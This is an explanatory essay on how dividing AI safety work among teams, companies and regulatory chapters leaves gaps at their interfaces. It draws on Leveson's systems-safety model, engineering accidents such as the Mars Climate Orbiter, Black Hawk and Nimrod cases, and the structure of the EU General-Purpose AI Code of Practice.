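# Gaps between workstreams in divided AI safety regimes

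## What does it mean to divide safety oversight, and where can gaps arise?

Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, usually divide safety work among several groups. One group tests a model for dangerous abilities, another builds safeguards, and others handle copyright or public documentation. Each group is responsible for its own part, so when a danger comes from how the parts fit together, it may be nobody's responsibility.

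Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Its evaluation team measures how much the model could help an amateur break into computer networks. The model has no web access yet, and the team finds that its knowledge of software flaws is too old to be of much use to an attacker. The safeguards team therefore adds only light filters, since heavy ones would also obstruct legitimate security work. Four months later, a product team adds web search. Its launch checklist covers only speed and compliance with the company's privacy policy, so that is all it checks. The model can now read about flaws disclosed the previous week, but its filters were chosen for a model without web access. Although every team did its job, nobody reassessed the model, search and filters together.

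The company is invented, but its mistake is easy to make. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or less effective tools than it will have in later use. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary page on the 2,500-question knowledge test of that name, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools. A test without tools would have understated what the model could do with them, although an exam score is a poor measure of danger and the two figures do not isolate the effect of web access.

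European rules already cover this case. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) dates from 10 July 2025. One part of it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as access to additional tools, has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full new assessment before customers receive the change. But a company can follow that rule only if somebody there recognises web search as such a change and knows whom to tell.

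### Basic terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and can carry out many tasks, from translation to programming. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds a chat window, filters and tools. In the example, the system changed but the model stayed the same. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on whole systems, including their tools, and explains why methods from older industries transfer badly to them. Engineers in nuclear power or aerospace can often list in advance the ways a plant or an aircraft might fail. Nobody can do this with confidence for a general-purpose system, because it operates in open-ended settings.

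A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. It applies to all of the company's most advanced systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a single system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it.

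A safety case's argument holds only within its stated scope and assumptions. In a sketch of such a case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, then must prepare a new case. A safety case at the invented company would have included a similar condition, "no web access", and somebody would have had to notice when it no longer held.

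A workstream is a part of a safety effort with its own people, responsibilities and output, such as risk assessment or copyright. An interface is any point where one workstream, team or component relies on another's information, decisions or assumptions. The two sides need not be in contact. The product team, for example, relied on the evaluation team's result without reading it. An interface risk arises from how the parts fit together, so nobody can see it by examining one part alone.

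The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), whose text is identical to the international standard ISO 31073, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". A risk is unowned when nobody has both the duty and the authority to manage it. At the invented company, the evaluation team had a duty to look for dangerous abilities but no power to delay a launch, while the product team could have delayed its own launch but had no duty to ask about hacking. Some interface risks do have owners, since a company can appoint a release manager who must approve every change. Risks that don't sit at an interface can also be unowned, because a company may never have thought of them.

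### Ways of dividing the work

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is divided by subject into three "separately authored" chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Dividing oversight by stage follows the risk-management standards. Ziosi and colleagues set out five stages: planning, which fixes the scope and the criteria; identification of what might go wrong; analysis of how likely and how severe it would be; evaluation of whether that is acceptable; and mitigation. A company can also divide the work more coarsely, with one group to assess risks, another to mitigate them, and a board or committee to govern both. However finely the work is divided, later stages inherit the scope of earlier ones. In the example, the light filters were reasonable for a scope that had left out the web.

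Safety frameworks tend to divide oversight by risk category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitor two to four domains, drawn from cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Each domain needs different specialists and tests, so it can easily end up with its own team.

Safety responsibilities in the AI supply chain are divided between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a developer that builds the model, a deployer that integrates it into a service, and downstream operators that may add further processing. A company that builds another company's model into its own AI system is a downstream provider. If a car's brakes fail, an engineer can often trace the fault to one supplier's part. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that faults are harder to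 trace in AI because when one company retrains another's model, their contributions mix. Different combinations of earlier components could produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not identify its source.

Researchers also divide the safety case, the argument that a system is safe, into modules. One group writes and reviews each module separately, but the module relies on other parts of the case for some of its claims. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, favours detailed sketches of part of a case because reviewers can check them for holes more easily than a high-level argument. Showing that each module is sound does not establish that the whole case is sound.

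These divisions apply at the same time. Someone who tests for cyber offence at a model developer works within one subject, one stage, one risk category and one link of the supply chain, and may supply evidence for one module. At each of these boundaries, she may rely on people she has never met.

Organisations divide safety oversight for good reasons. The most obvious is that few people have the expertise to judge both a biological-weapons test and a copyright policy. Separate teams can also work in parallel, which matters when deadlines are short. Under the Code, a company has two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so someone has to be ready to write it while others deal with the damage. Confidentiality also limits who may see all the information. Under the European Commission's safety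 chapter, the European AI Office receives the full risk report, apart from redactions that national-security law requires, while the public version can omit commercially sensitive details. Separation can also keep the people who check a product independent of those who sell it.

### Six kinds of gap

The most obvious gap is a risk that no one owns. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that at the AI Office it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. Inside companies, this gap often arises because risks are assigned by component. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that this leaves the boundaries between teams without an owner, and that the worst failures not covered by any team arise there. Iyer derived this from a model of team structures, not from observing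 real teams. The result assumes that teams building AI agents lack named owners for those boundaries, so it explains how the gap could arise but not how common it is.

Such a gap can remain even when people widely agree that somebody is responsible, because two responsible parties can each wait for the other to act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks and judged that governance bodies shared this high responsibility.

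Groups may also work from *conflicting assumptions*. Iyer gives the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian debt-recovery scheme that treated averaged income estimates as people's exact fortnightly income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but any program that treats a model's estimate as fact can make the same mistake.

*Information not passed on* is a gap in which knowledge exists but does not reach the group that needs it. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything, are an example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the model then treats some group of people unfairly, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the interaction between them.

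Dividing oversight by risk category can hide *risks that combine across categories*. A model might be moderately good at both persuasion and hacking, and stay below the company's threshold for each, yet be able to persuade an employee to reveal a password and then use it. Jackson and colleagues judge that current risk frameworks and modelling methods cannot handle the number of variables involved or their interactions. Merging the teams that assess persuasion and hacking would not by itself solve this, because they would still need a method for scoring the combined risk.

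Several safeguards may *depend on the same safeguard*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "foundational" for controls that other controls depend on, such as identity, logging and shared records. If the logs fail, investigators cannot trace which AI agent took an action, and the team that should undo the damage may not know what to undo. When a single condition defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common cause. Two teams that each count the other's safeguard as a backup may therefore have less protection than they think.

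The last gap arises when a change reaches one group but not another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how an update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation's knowledge, and that organisation may be unable to reverse the change. Afterwards, the downstream company can blame the update, while the upstream company can blame how its customer integrated the model.

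A single failure can involve several of these gaps. In the web-search example, the product team knew about the change but the safeguards team did not, the evaluation team had not stated with its result that it tested without web access, and nobody was responsible for asking.

### Counting the interfaces

The number of combinations of workstreams where gaps can arise grows faster than the number of workstreams. With *n* workstreams, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each workstream can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. There are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more, because each workstream can be included or left out, which gives 2ⁿ selections, of which one is empty and *n* have only one member.

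| Workstreams | Pairs | Groups of three | Larger groups | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 163 | 247 |

Doubling the workstreams from four to eight thus more than quadruples the pairs and multiplies the combinations by over twenty. These figures count possible interactions, and most combinations are harmless. For example, a new procedure for copyright complaints is unlikely to affect a test for nerve-agent knowledge. The difficulty is finding the few combinations that matter without examining all 247.

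In studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer needed three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that testing pairs is not enough, but that in several studies, testing all four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing had found. If divided safety work followed the same pattern, a company with eight workstreams could start by checking its 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and leave the 163 larger groups for later.

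Nobody has shown that it does. Teams often leave their assumptions about one another unwritten, which makes them harder to list than the settings of a program. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies have no standardised way to list dependencies or interface responsibilities when they set the scope of their risk management, and that this creates "blind spots at integration points". At the invented company, the evaluation team and the product team exchanged no documents, so a list of which teams did would have missed the pair that mattered.

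## How can a system fail when every part has done its job?

Engineers encountered this problem in spacecraft and chemical plants long before general-purpose AI models existed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on it.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions, and a system is safe if it causes no unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Under the older view, which Leveson argues confuses the two properties, accidents happen because something breaks, so engineers prevent them by making each part more dependable.

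Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe that crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious electrical signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their software shut off the descent engines, and the lander fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so sturdier legs and a more dependable computer would not have prevented the crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which a part breaks.

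Leveson points out in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that nobody can tell whether a valve is safe by examining only the valve. An inspector can establish that it opens and closes as specified, but whether that is safe depends on the plant around it. Safety is therefore an *emergent* property, which belongs to the whole and not to any part. Anyone who analyses a system piece by piece assumes that the pieces operate independently, that each behaves the same alone as in the whole, and that the way they fit together is simple enough to consider separately. A company that divides its safety work among teams makes the same assumptions. In the web-search example, the second assumption was false, because the model could do more with search than when the evaluation team tested it.

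### Control loops and process models

STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. An analyst starts with a constraint, a condition that must always hold, such as "the train doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform". Something must enforce the constraint, often a controller, which is a person, team or machine that issues commands to keep a process safe and receives feedback on it. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a process model, which is its picture of the current state of what it controls. A thermostat's process model is little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's includes the position and course of every aircraft in the sector.

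Controllers also control one another. A legislature constrains a regulator, the regulator constrains a company's management, and management constrains the company's projects. Each level reports back to the one above. After an accident, an investigator using STAMP asks which constraint the system violated and why the controls at each level did not enforce it.

According to Leveson, interaction accidents usually involve a process model that doesn't match reality. As a result, a controller may:

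- issue an unsafe command;
- omit a command that safety requires;
- issue the right command too early or too late;
- stop a command too soon or apply it for too long.

An accident can also happen when the commands are right but nobody carries them out. Leveson's hazard-analysis procedure, STPA, uses the four kinds of unsafe command to look for accidents before they occur.

At the invented AI company, the safeguards team was a controller and its filters were its commands. In the team's process model, the AI model had no web access, which stopped being true when the product team added search. The safeguards team received no feedback about the change, so it did not issue the stronger filters that safety now required.

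Feedback can be misleading as well as missing. In some accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room indicator showed that power had reached a valve but not the valve's position. An AI company could make the same mistake with a dashboard that records whether a filter is switched on but not whether it blocks anything.

Leveson uses Jacques Leplat's term *asynchronous evolution* for cases where one part of a system changes and related parts do not. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's guidance software but flew a different trajectory, and it was lost shortly after launch. Engineers who analysed early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children. Leveson recommends that analysts record such assumptions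 where later teams can find them, and that somebody keep checking whether they still hold.

### Boundary areas and overlap areas

With several controllers, each one's process model must also agree with the others'. Leplat suggested that accidents are most likely in two places.

In a *boundary area*, two controllers run separate processes that meet, and responsibility for the meeting point is often poorly defined. At an iron and steel plant Leplat described, a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When the signal stopped working, the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. Another researcher, Faverge, linked such problems to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager, since communication gets harder as the number of levels increases.

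The same thing happened with a US military satellite called Milstar. Somebody made a typing error in the flight data for the rocket carrying it, and the launch failed. Several groups were responsible for testing and assurance, but none had tested the software with the actual flight data, and each assumed that another had.

In an *overlap area*, two controllers act on the same process or must cooperate to perform one function, so their commands can conflict. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over southern Germany. The automatic onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gave one set of instructions, and the air traffic controller gave another. One crew followed TCAS, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. They would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same source.

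Fixing a boundary gap means making somebody responsible for it, while an overlap needs a rule about whose command prevails. A manager who closes a boundary gap by making two teams responsible may turn it into an overlap. Even when two teams share a task, it may go undone, as in an example of overlap that Leveson takes from the Black Hawk shootdown.

### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, on 11 December 1998. Lloyd (1999), in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, gave its cost as $125 million. The contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

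NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to one file. The orbiter steadied itself with flywheels, which gathered momentum as sunlight pushed on its asymmetrical solar array. Small thrusters fired from time to time to remove that momentum, and each firing slightly changed the orbiter's course. A program on the ground calculated this effect and wrote it to the file for the navigators. The file's specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound of force equals about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

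The error mattered more because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter 180 degrees each day so that the momentum would cancel out. They later dropped the plan as unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

There were several chances to notice the error. For the first four months, formatting errors made the file unusable, so the navigators estimated the effects of each thruster firing from emails announcing it. In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the file with its formatting fixed, they could see that something was wrong with the data. They had trouble finding the cause because they could directly measure only motion along the line between the Earth and the craft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The orbiter's own computer used the correct units and sent its results to Earth,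 but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

During the spring and summer, staff worried about disagreements between different estimates of the course. They reported these only informally, by email, instead of through JPL's formal procedure for anomalies. That procedure would have required somebody to follow each one up until it was resolved. The estimates of how close the orbiter would come to Mars then fell as it approached:

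| Time of estimate | Lowest altitude on arrival |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction, 8 September | 226 km |
| Week before arrival | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive down to about 80 km, so even the last altitude estimate before arrival was above the limit. Staff discussed one more correction to raise the course, but they had not prepared the procedure, and the arrival sequence already running on board left no time. On 23 September the signal vanished 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. Four days later, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The units error was discovered two days after that.

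One part did fail here, by Leveson's definition, because the ground program broke its written specification. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains that the specification was clear but that neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. The division of work let the mistake persist for nine months. The two teams assumed different units, and information that could have exposed the mismatch did not reach the people who needed it.

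Investigators also had trouble finding out who was responsible for the whole mission. In the board's second report, NASA (2000) recorded that the questions "Who's in charge?" and "Who is the mission manager?" kept coming up. One interviewee named the flight operations manager, who was filling the role unofficially. The mission also had no systems engineer during the flight to connect the spacecraft, its instruments and the ground operation. The board recommended making every partner's responsibilities explicit and appointing a visible leader of the whole operation.

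A report dated 10 November 1999 urged the Polar Lander project to appoint a mission manager and a mission systems engineer, but the lander was due to arrive on 3 December. Anyone appointed in those three weeks would still have had to discover the interaction between the legs and the software that the designers had missed.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Far more people had followed their instructions than in the orbiter case.

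An Army base controlled the helicopters' flights, and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. Their nearest common commander was far above both in the chain of command, and the bases communicated poorly. The helicopters normally flew only in the boundary areas of the no-fly zone, where procedures for handling aircraft were vague.

Nobody on board the AWACS, the radar aircraft that monitored the zone, thought it was their job to identify and track aircraft north of the 36th parallel. The surveillance officer believed that she had to do this only south of that line, and the controller for the area to the north believed that the surveillance officer was also doing it there.

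The F-15 pilots could not reach the Army's Black Hawk helicopters by radio because the Air Force had fitted the fighters with new jam-resistant radios, whose broadcasts the helicopters' older radios could not receive. Planners had foreseen this kind of problem, and the F-15 pilots had orders to use an older radio mode for a list of friendly aircraft types, but the list omitted the Black Hawk.

The helicopters were also on a different frequency from the one required in the zone. Leveson cites an independent account that the operation's US commander had exempted helicopters from this rule to reduce a different danger, so the pilots were obeying orders. The exemption, meant as a precaution against one hazard, had removed a protection against another. The official accident report presents the difference in frequency as one event in a chain, as if the pilots had forgotten to switch.

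The case shows two of the gaps described earlier. No one was responsible for tracking in the north, and one service's equipment changed without the other adjusting to it. The arrangements had also decayed as the mission changed and a person important to communication between the Army and the Air Force left.

Investigators identified 130 factors in the shootdown. The military court-martialled only the senior director on the AWACS and acquitted him. Leveson concludes that learning more about an accident makes it harder to find one person responsible but easier to find ways to prevent the next one. One small fix, adding the Black Hawk to the list, would have dealt with the radio mode, though the pilots would still have needed a common frequency. But somebody had to be responsible for keeping the list complete when either service changed its equipment. A common commander closer to the flights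 would have been better placed to do that than two bases that communicated badly.

### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, had led the government's independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

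Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a hot-air duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, but most of the wreckage had disappeared. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. On Haddon-Cave's account, the danger had built up over twenty years, as engineers installed the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

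Work on the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the combination of fuel and heat. On paper, the safety case had a specialist author, an owner and an outside check. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the duct, was one of those it had not properly assessed. At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, then signed off without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team later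 classified H73 as "Tolerable".

The safeguards therefore depended on one another. QinetiQ's approval rested on the same misleading presentation that had reassured the ministry, so it was not the independent evidence it appeared to be, and three organisations gave little more protection than one.

Of the three cases, Nimrod gives the weakest support for the claim that division itself is dangerous, because each organisation also did its own job badly. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and criticised named managers in all three organisations. Many people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and a single team could have made that assumption too. Dividing the work made the assumption easier to act on, because the ministry could rely on its contractor and adviser. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's team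 had "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ never clarified its role.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house, so that the organisation answerable for the aircraft would do the thinking, but he also wanted an independent authority to oversee airworthiness. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The accepted recommendations included the independent authority and a new structure of "Duty Holders", people with personal responsibility for safety.

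### Hindsight and the missing successes

Everyone who investigated these accidents knew how they had ended. An email about inconsistent course estimates was one of many messages reaching a team that was running three Mars missions, though in hindsight it looks like a warning.

Investigators also have to decide which events to include and where to stop. NASA's rules defined a root cause as the first action in the chain that policy, procedure or individual compliance could have controlled. Under that definition, the orbiter board named the wrong units as the one root cause and listed eight contributing causes. If it had stopped at a different point, it could have named the decision to run the mission with so few staff as the root cause. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* shows how much this choice matters, using the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali,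 Colombia. The pilot entered "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for that entry, all consistent with the facts, including pilot error, the computer's design, the airline's training and the absence of an international standard.

STAMP has this problem too. Leveson holds that in any accident, either the controls did not enforce a safety constraint or nobody followed the right commands. An investigator who accepts this will find a control problem every time. This makes STAMP a good checklist for seeing what others overlook, but an accident that fits the model is not evidence that it is true.

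A more serious difficulty is that there are no reports on projects that did not fail. Suppose 1,000 projects divide their work and leave some interface without an owner, and three end in disaster because of it. All three accident reports will describe an unowned interface, although the other 997 projects came to no harm. Leveson's statement that interfaces play a part in most accidents has the same limitation. It gives the share of accidents that involve interfaces, but a manager deciding how to organise a project needs to know how often interfaces lead to accidents.

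One figure from the steel industry comes closer. In a study that Leplat cites, 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where groups worked together, although these were only a small percentage of all areas. If "small" meant 10%, a shared area would have had about 18 times as many incidents as an unshared one, since 67/10 is about 18 times 33/90. But shared areas may also have had the heaviest traffic and the most dangerous machinery, which could explain some of the difference.

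A long run without accidents may mean that the interfaces are sound, or that the one dangerous combination has not yet occurred. The divided operations project that lost the Mars Climate Orbiter was already running another spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, and NASA noted that JPL's interplanetary navigation had worked well for 30 years. But the investigation board found that this record had encouraged people to think of orbiting Mars as routine. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had the same effect.

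Budget pressure also complicates the comparison. The orbiter flew under a NASA policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", and before its arrival only a team leader and one navigator handled its navigation. *The Nimrod Review* describes pressure on the Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the aircraft, to reduce its output costs by 20% in five years. Perhaps better-staffed teams would have caught both problems even with the work divided in the same way. Three accidents cannot separate the effect of dividing work from the effect of understaffing, though they do show that divided work can fail in this way and that people can die as a result.

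### Perrow against Leveson

The recommendations after these accidents assume that a better organisation could have prevented them. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who coined the term "system accident", doubted this. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) set out his argument and then reply to it in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

After Three Mile Island, Perrow proposed that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully anticipate. The other is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand and stop it. Adding safety devices doesn't solve the problem, because each device adds new interactions. If Perrow is right, even a company that assigns an owner to every known interface will have accidents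 at interfaces nobody knew about.

Two NASA cases support his point about extra devices. Managers approved the last launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly because each joint in its boosters had two rubber seals, which made the launch seem safer than it was. When the first seal failed, so did the second. Leveson also describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

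Leveson and colleagues first reply that Perrow's classification predicts accidents poorly. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. He placed manufacturing among the least dangerous, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by its accident record, which would make the theory circular. The nuclear example is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because, as Leveson and colleagues acknowledge, the near-misses collected by the political scientist Scott Sagan can support either the view that the weapons were well protected or the view that everyone was lucky.

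Their second reply, which bears more directly on divided work, is that engineers choose much of a system's complexity and coupling, so neither is a fixed feature of an industry. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided it. They split the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, limited the points at which one controller hands an aircraft to another, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Safeguards don't have to add complexity either. Leveson describes a high-voltage outlet behind a door that forms part of the circuit. Opening the door cuts the power, so the outlet needs no sensor, alarm or operator.

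Air traffic control is the best example here of division making a system safer, but it does not wholly refute Perrow. Leveson and colleagues list TCAS among the devices that help keep aircraft apart, but in 2002 its instructions contradicted the controller's over Germany. A second safeguard had created a new conflict, as Perrow would expect. A clear rule about which instruction to obey would have prevented it, as Leveson would expect, but people had to recognise the conflict before they could write an effective rule.

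The two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Leveson and colleagues accept that complex systems are likely to have more accidents, and that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. They reject only the conclusion that accidents are therefore inevitable. They argue that an organisation can decide how much efficiency to give up for safety.

An AI company can make that choice about its teams. It can forbid a product team from connecting a new tool until the evaluation team has tested the combination, and accept slower launches. It has less choice about what happens inside a model. Leveson and colleagues distinguish the natural properties of a process, such as a nuclear reaction, from the design of the system that controls it. A general-purpose model resembles the reaction more than the control system, because its developers train it and then have to find out how its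 abilities combine. If a model's skills at persuasion and hacking reinforce each other, no engineer designed that interaction, and redrawing the boundary between two teams can't remove it. The company can still decide whether the model gets access to email, the web or anybody's passwords.

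## How was the EU's code for general-purpose AI divided, and what falls between its parts?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets two groups of duties for companies that develop general-purpose models. Under Article 53, they must document their models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 applies only to the few developers whose models carry *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They must also assess and reduce that risk, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. Both articles are brief, so the Code spells out how a company can comply. Signing it does not prove compliance, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

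### From four working groups to three chapters

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. The other three divided systemic risk by stage: Group 2 took identification and assessment, Group 3 technical mitigation, and Group 4 governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July, more than two months late.

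The AI Office had also planned for one chair to coordinate the groups and consolidate their drafts. It never appointed a coordinator, although its staff worked with the chairs on consistency and gave them legal advice. A law professor who co-chaired the copyright work has since argued that the lack of a coordinator made the Code more fragmented. He is well informed but not neutral, because he took part in the process, and every chair signed a confidentiality declaration that restricts what they may reveal until July 2030.

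The parts of the code became more separate and less alike between the first draft and the third. The first draft was a single 36-page document with a common preamble. The third was four documents, one containing the shared preamble and the list of commitments, and one each for transparency, copyright and safety. By then the copyright section was in dense legal language, the transparency section had gained a form to fill in, and the safety section ran to 61 pages, with diagrams and a glossary.

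The final chapters do not match the working groups, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online guide from a non-profit concerned with AI risk, shows that Group 1's work became two chapters, while the work of the three safety groups, Groups 2, 3 and 4, became one. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists nine authors for that single chapter. The chapters follow the law, since Article 55 treats assessing and mitigating systemic risk as one set of duties, while documentation and copyright are separate duties under Article 53.

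The safety groups therefore had to reconcile their work in one text, but nobody had to reconcile the three chapters with each other, so gaps are more likely between the chapters than between the stages of risk management.

Companies can also sign the chapters separately. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Act provides only for the reverse case, in which a company whose models carry no systemic risk limits itself to the Article 53 duties. The copyright co-chair concludes that there are in effect three codes. The Act's legal duties apply whichever chapters a company signs, but companies that build on xAI's models cannot count on receiving the Code's standard documentation.

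### Test results and the limits of safeguards

A company that builds a homework tutor on another company's model needs to know what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. The Code covers this information in two chapters written for different readers.

The transparency chapter contains the *Model Documentation Form*, in which a developer records facts about its model. The Form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers or several of these. The items for downstream providers include the acceptable use policy, the software the model needs, and a description (up to 300 words) of the kinds of system the model does or does not suit. The Form has no field for test results, the tools that testers gave the model, or known weaknesses in its safeguards.

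Under the safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, the developer must send a risk report to the AI Office. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must also describe every safeguard and its limitations, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the case for calling the risks acceptable would no longer hold. The AI Office can obtain more detailed descriptions on request. The public receives only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

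| Information | AI Office | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | On request | Yes, without having to ask | Publication recommended |
| Test results | In full | No field in the Form | High-level summary, where necessary |
| Limits of the safeguards | Yes | No field in the Form | High-level description of the safeguards, minus sensitive details |
| Conditions that would undermine the safety argument | Yes | No field in the Form | Not among the required contents |

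Suppose the product team in the web-search example had worked for a different company from the evaluators. The developer would have had to tell the AI Office that its argument depended on the model having no web access, but the safety chapter would not have required it to tell the company that was about to add web search. The developer must also report to the AI Office its assumptions about how other companies will build its model into their systems, although those companies are the ones who could say whether the assumptions are right.

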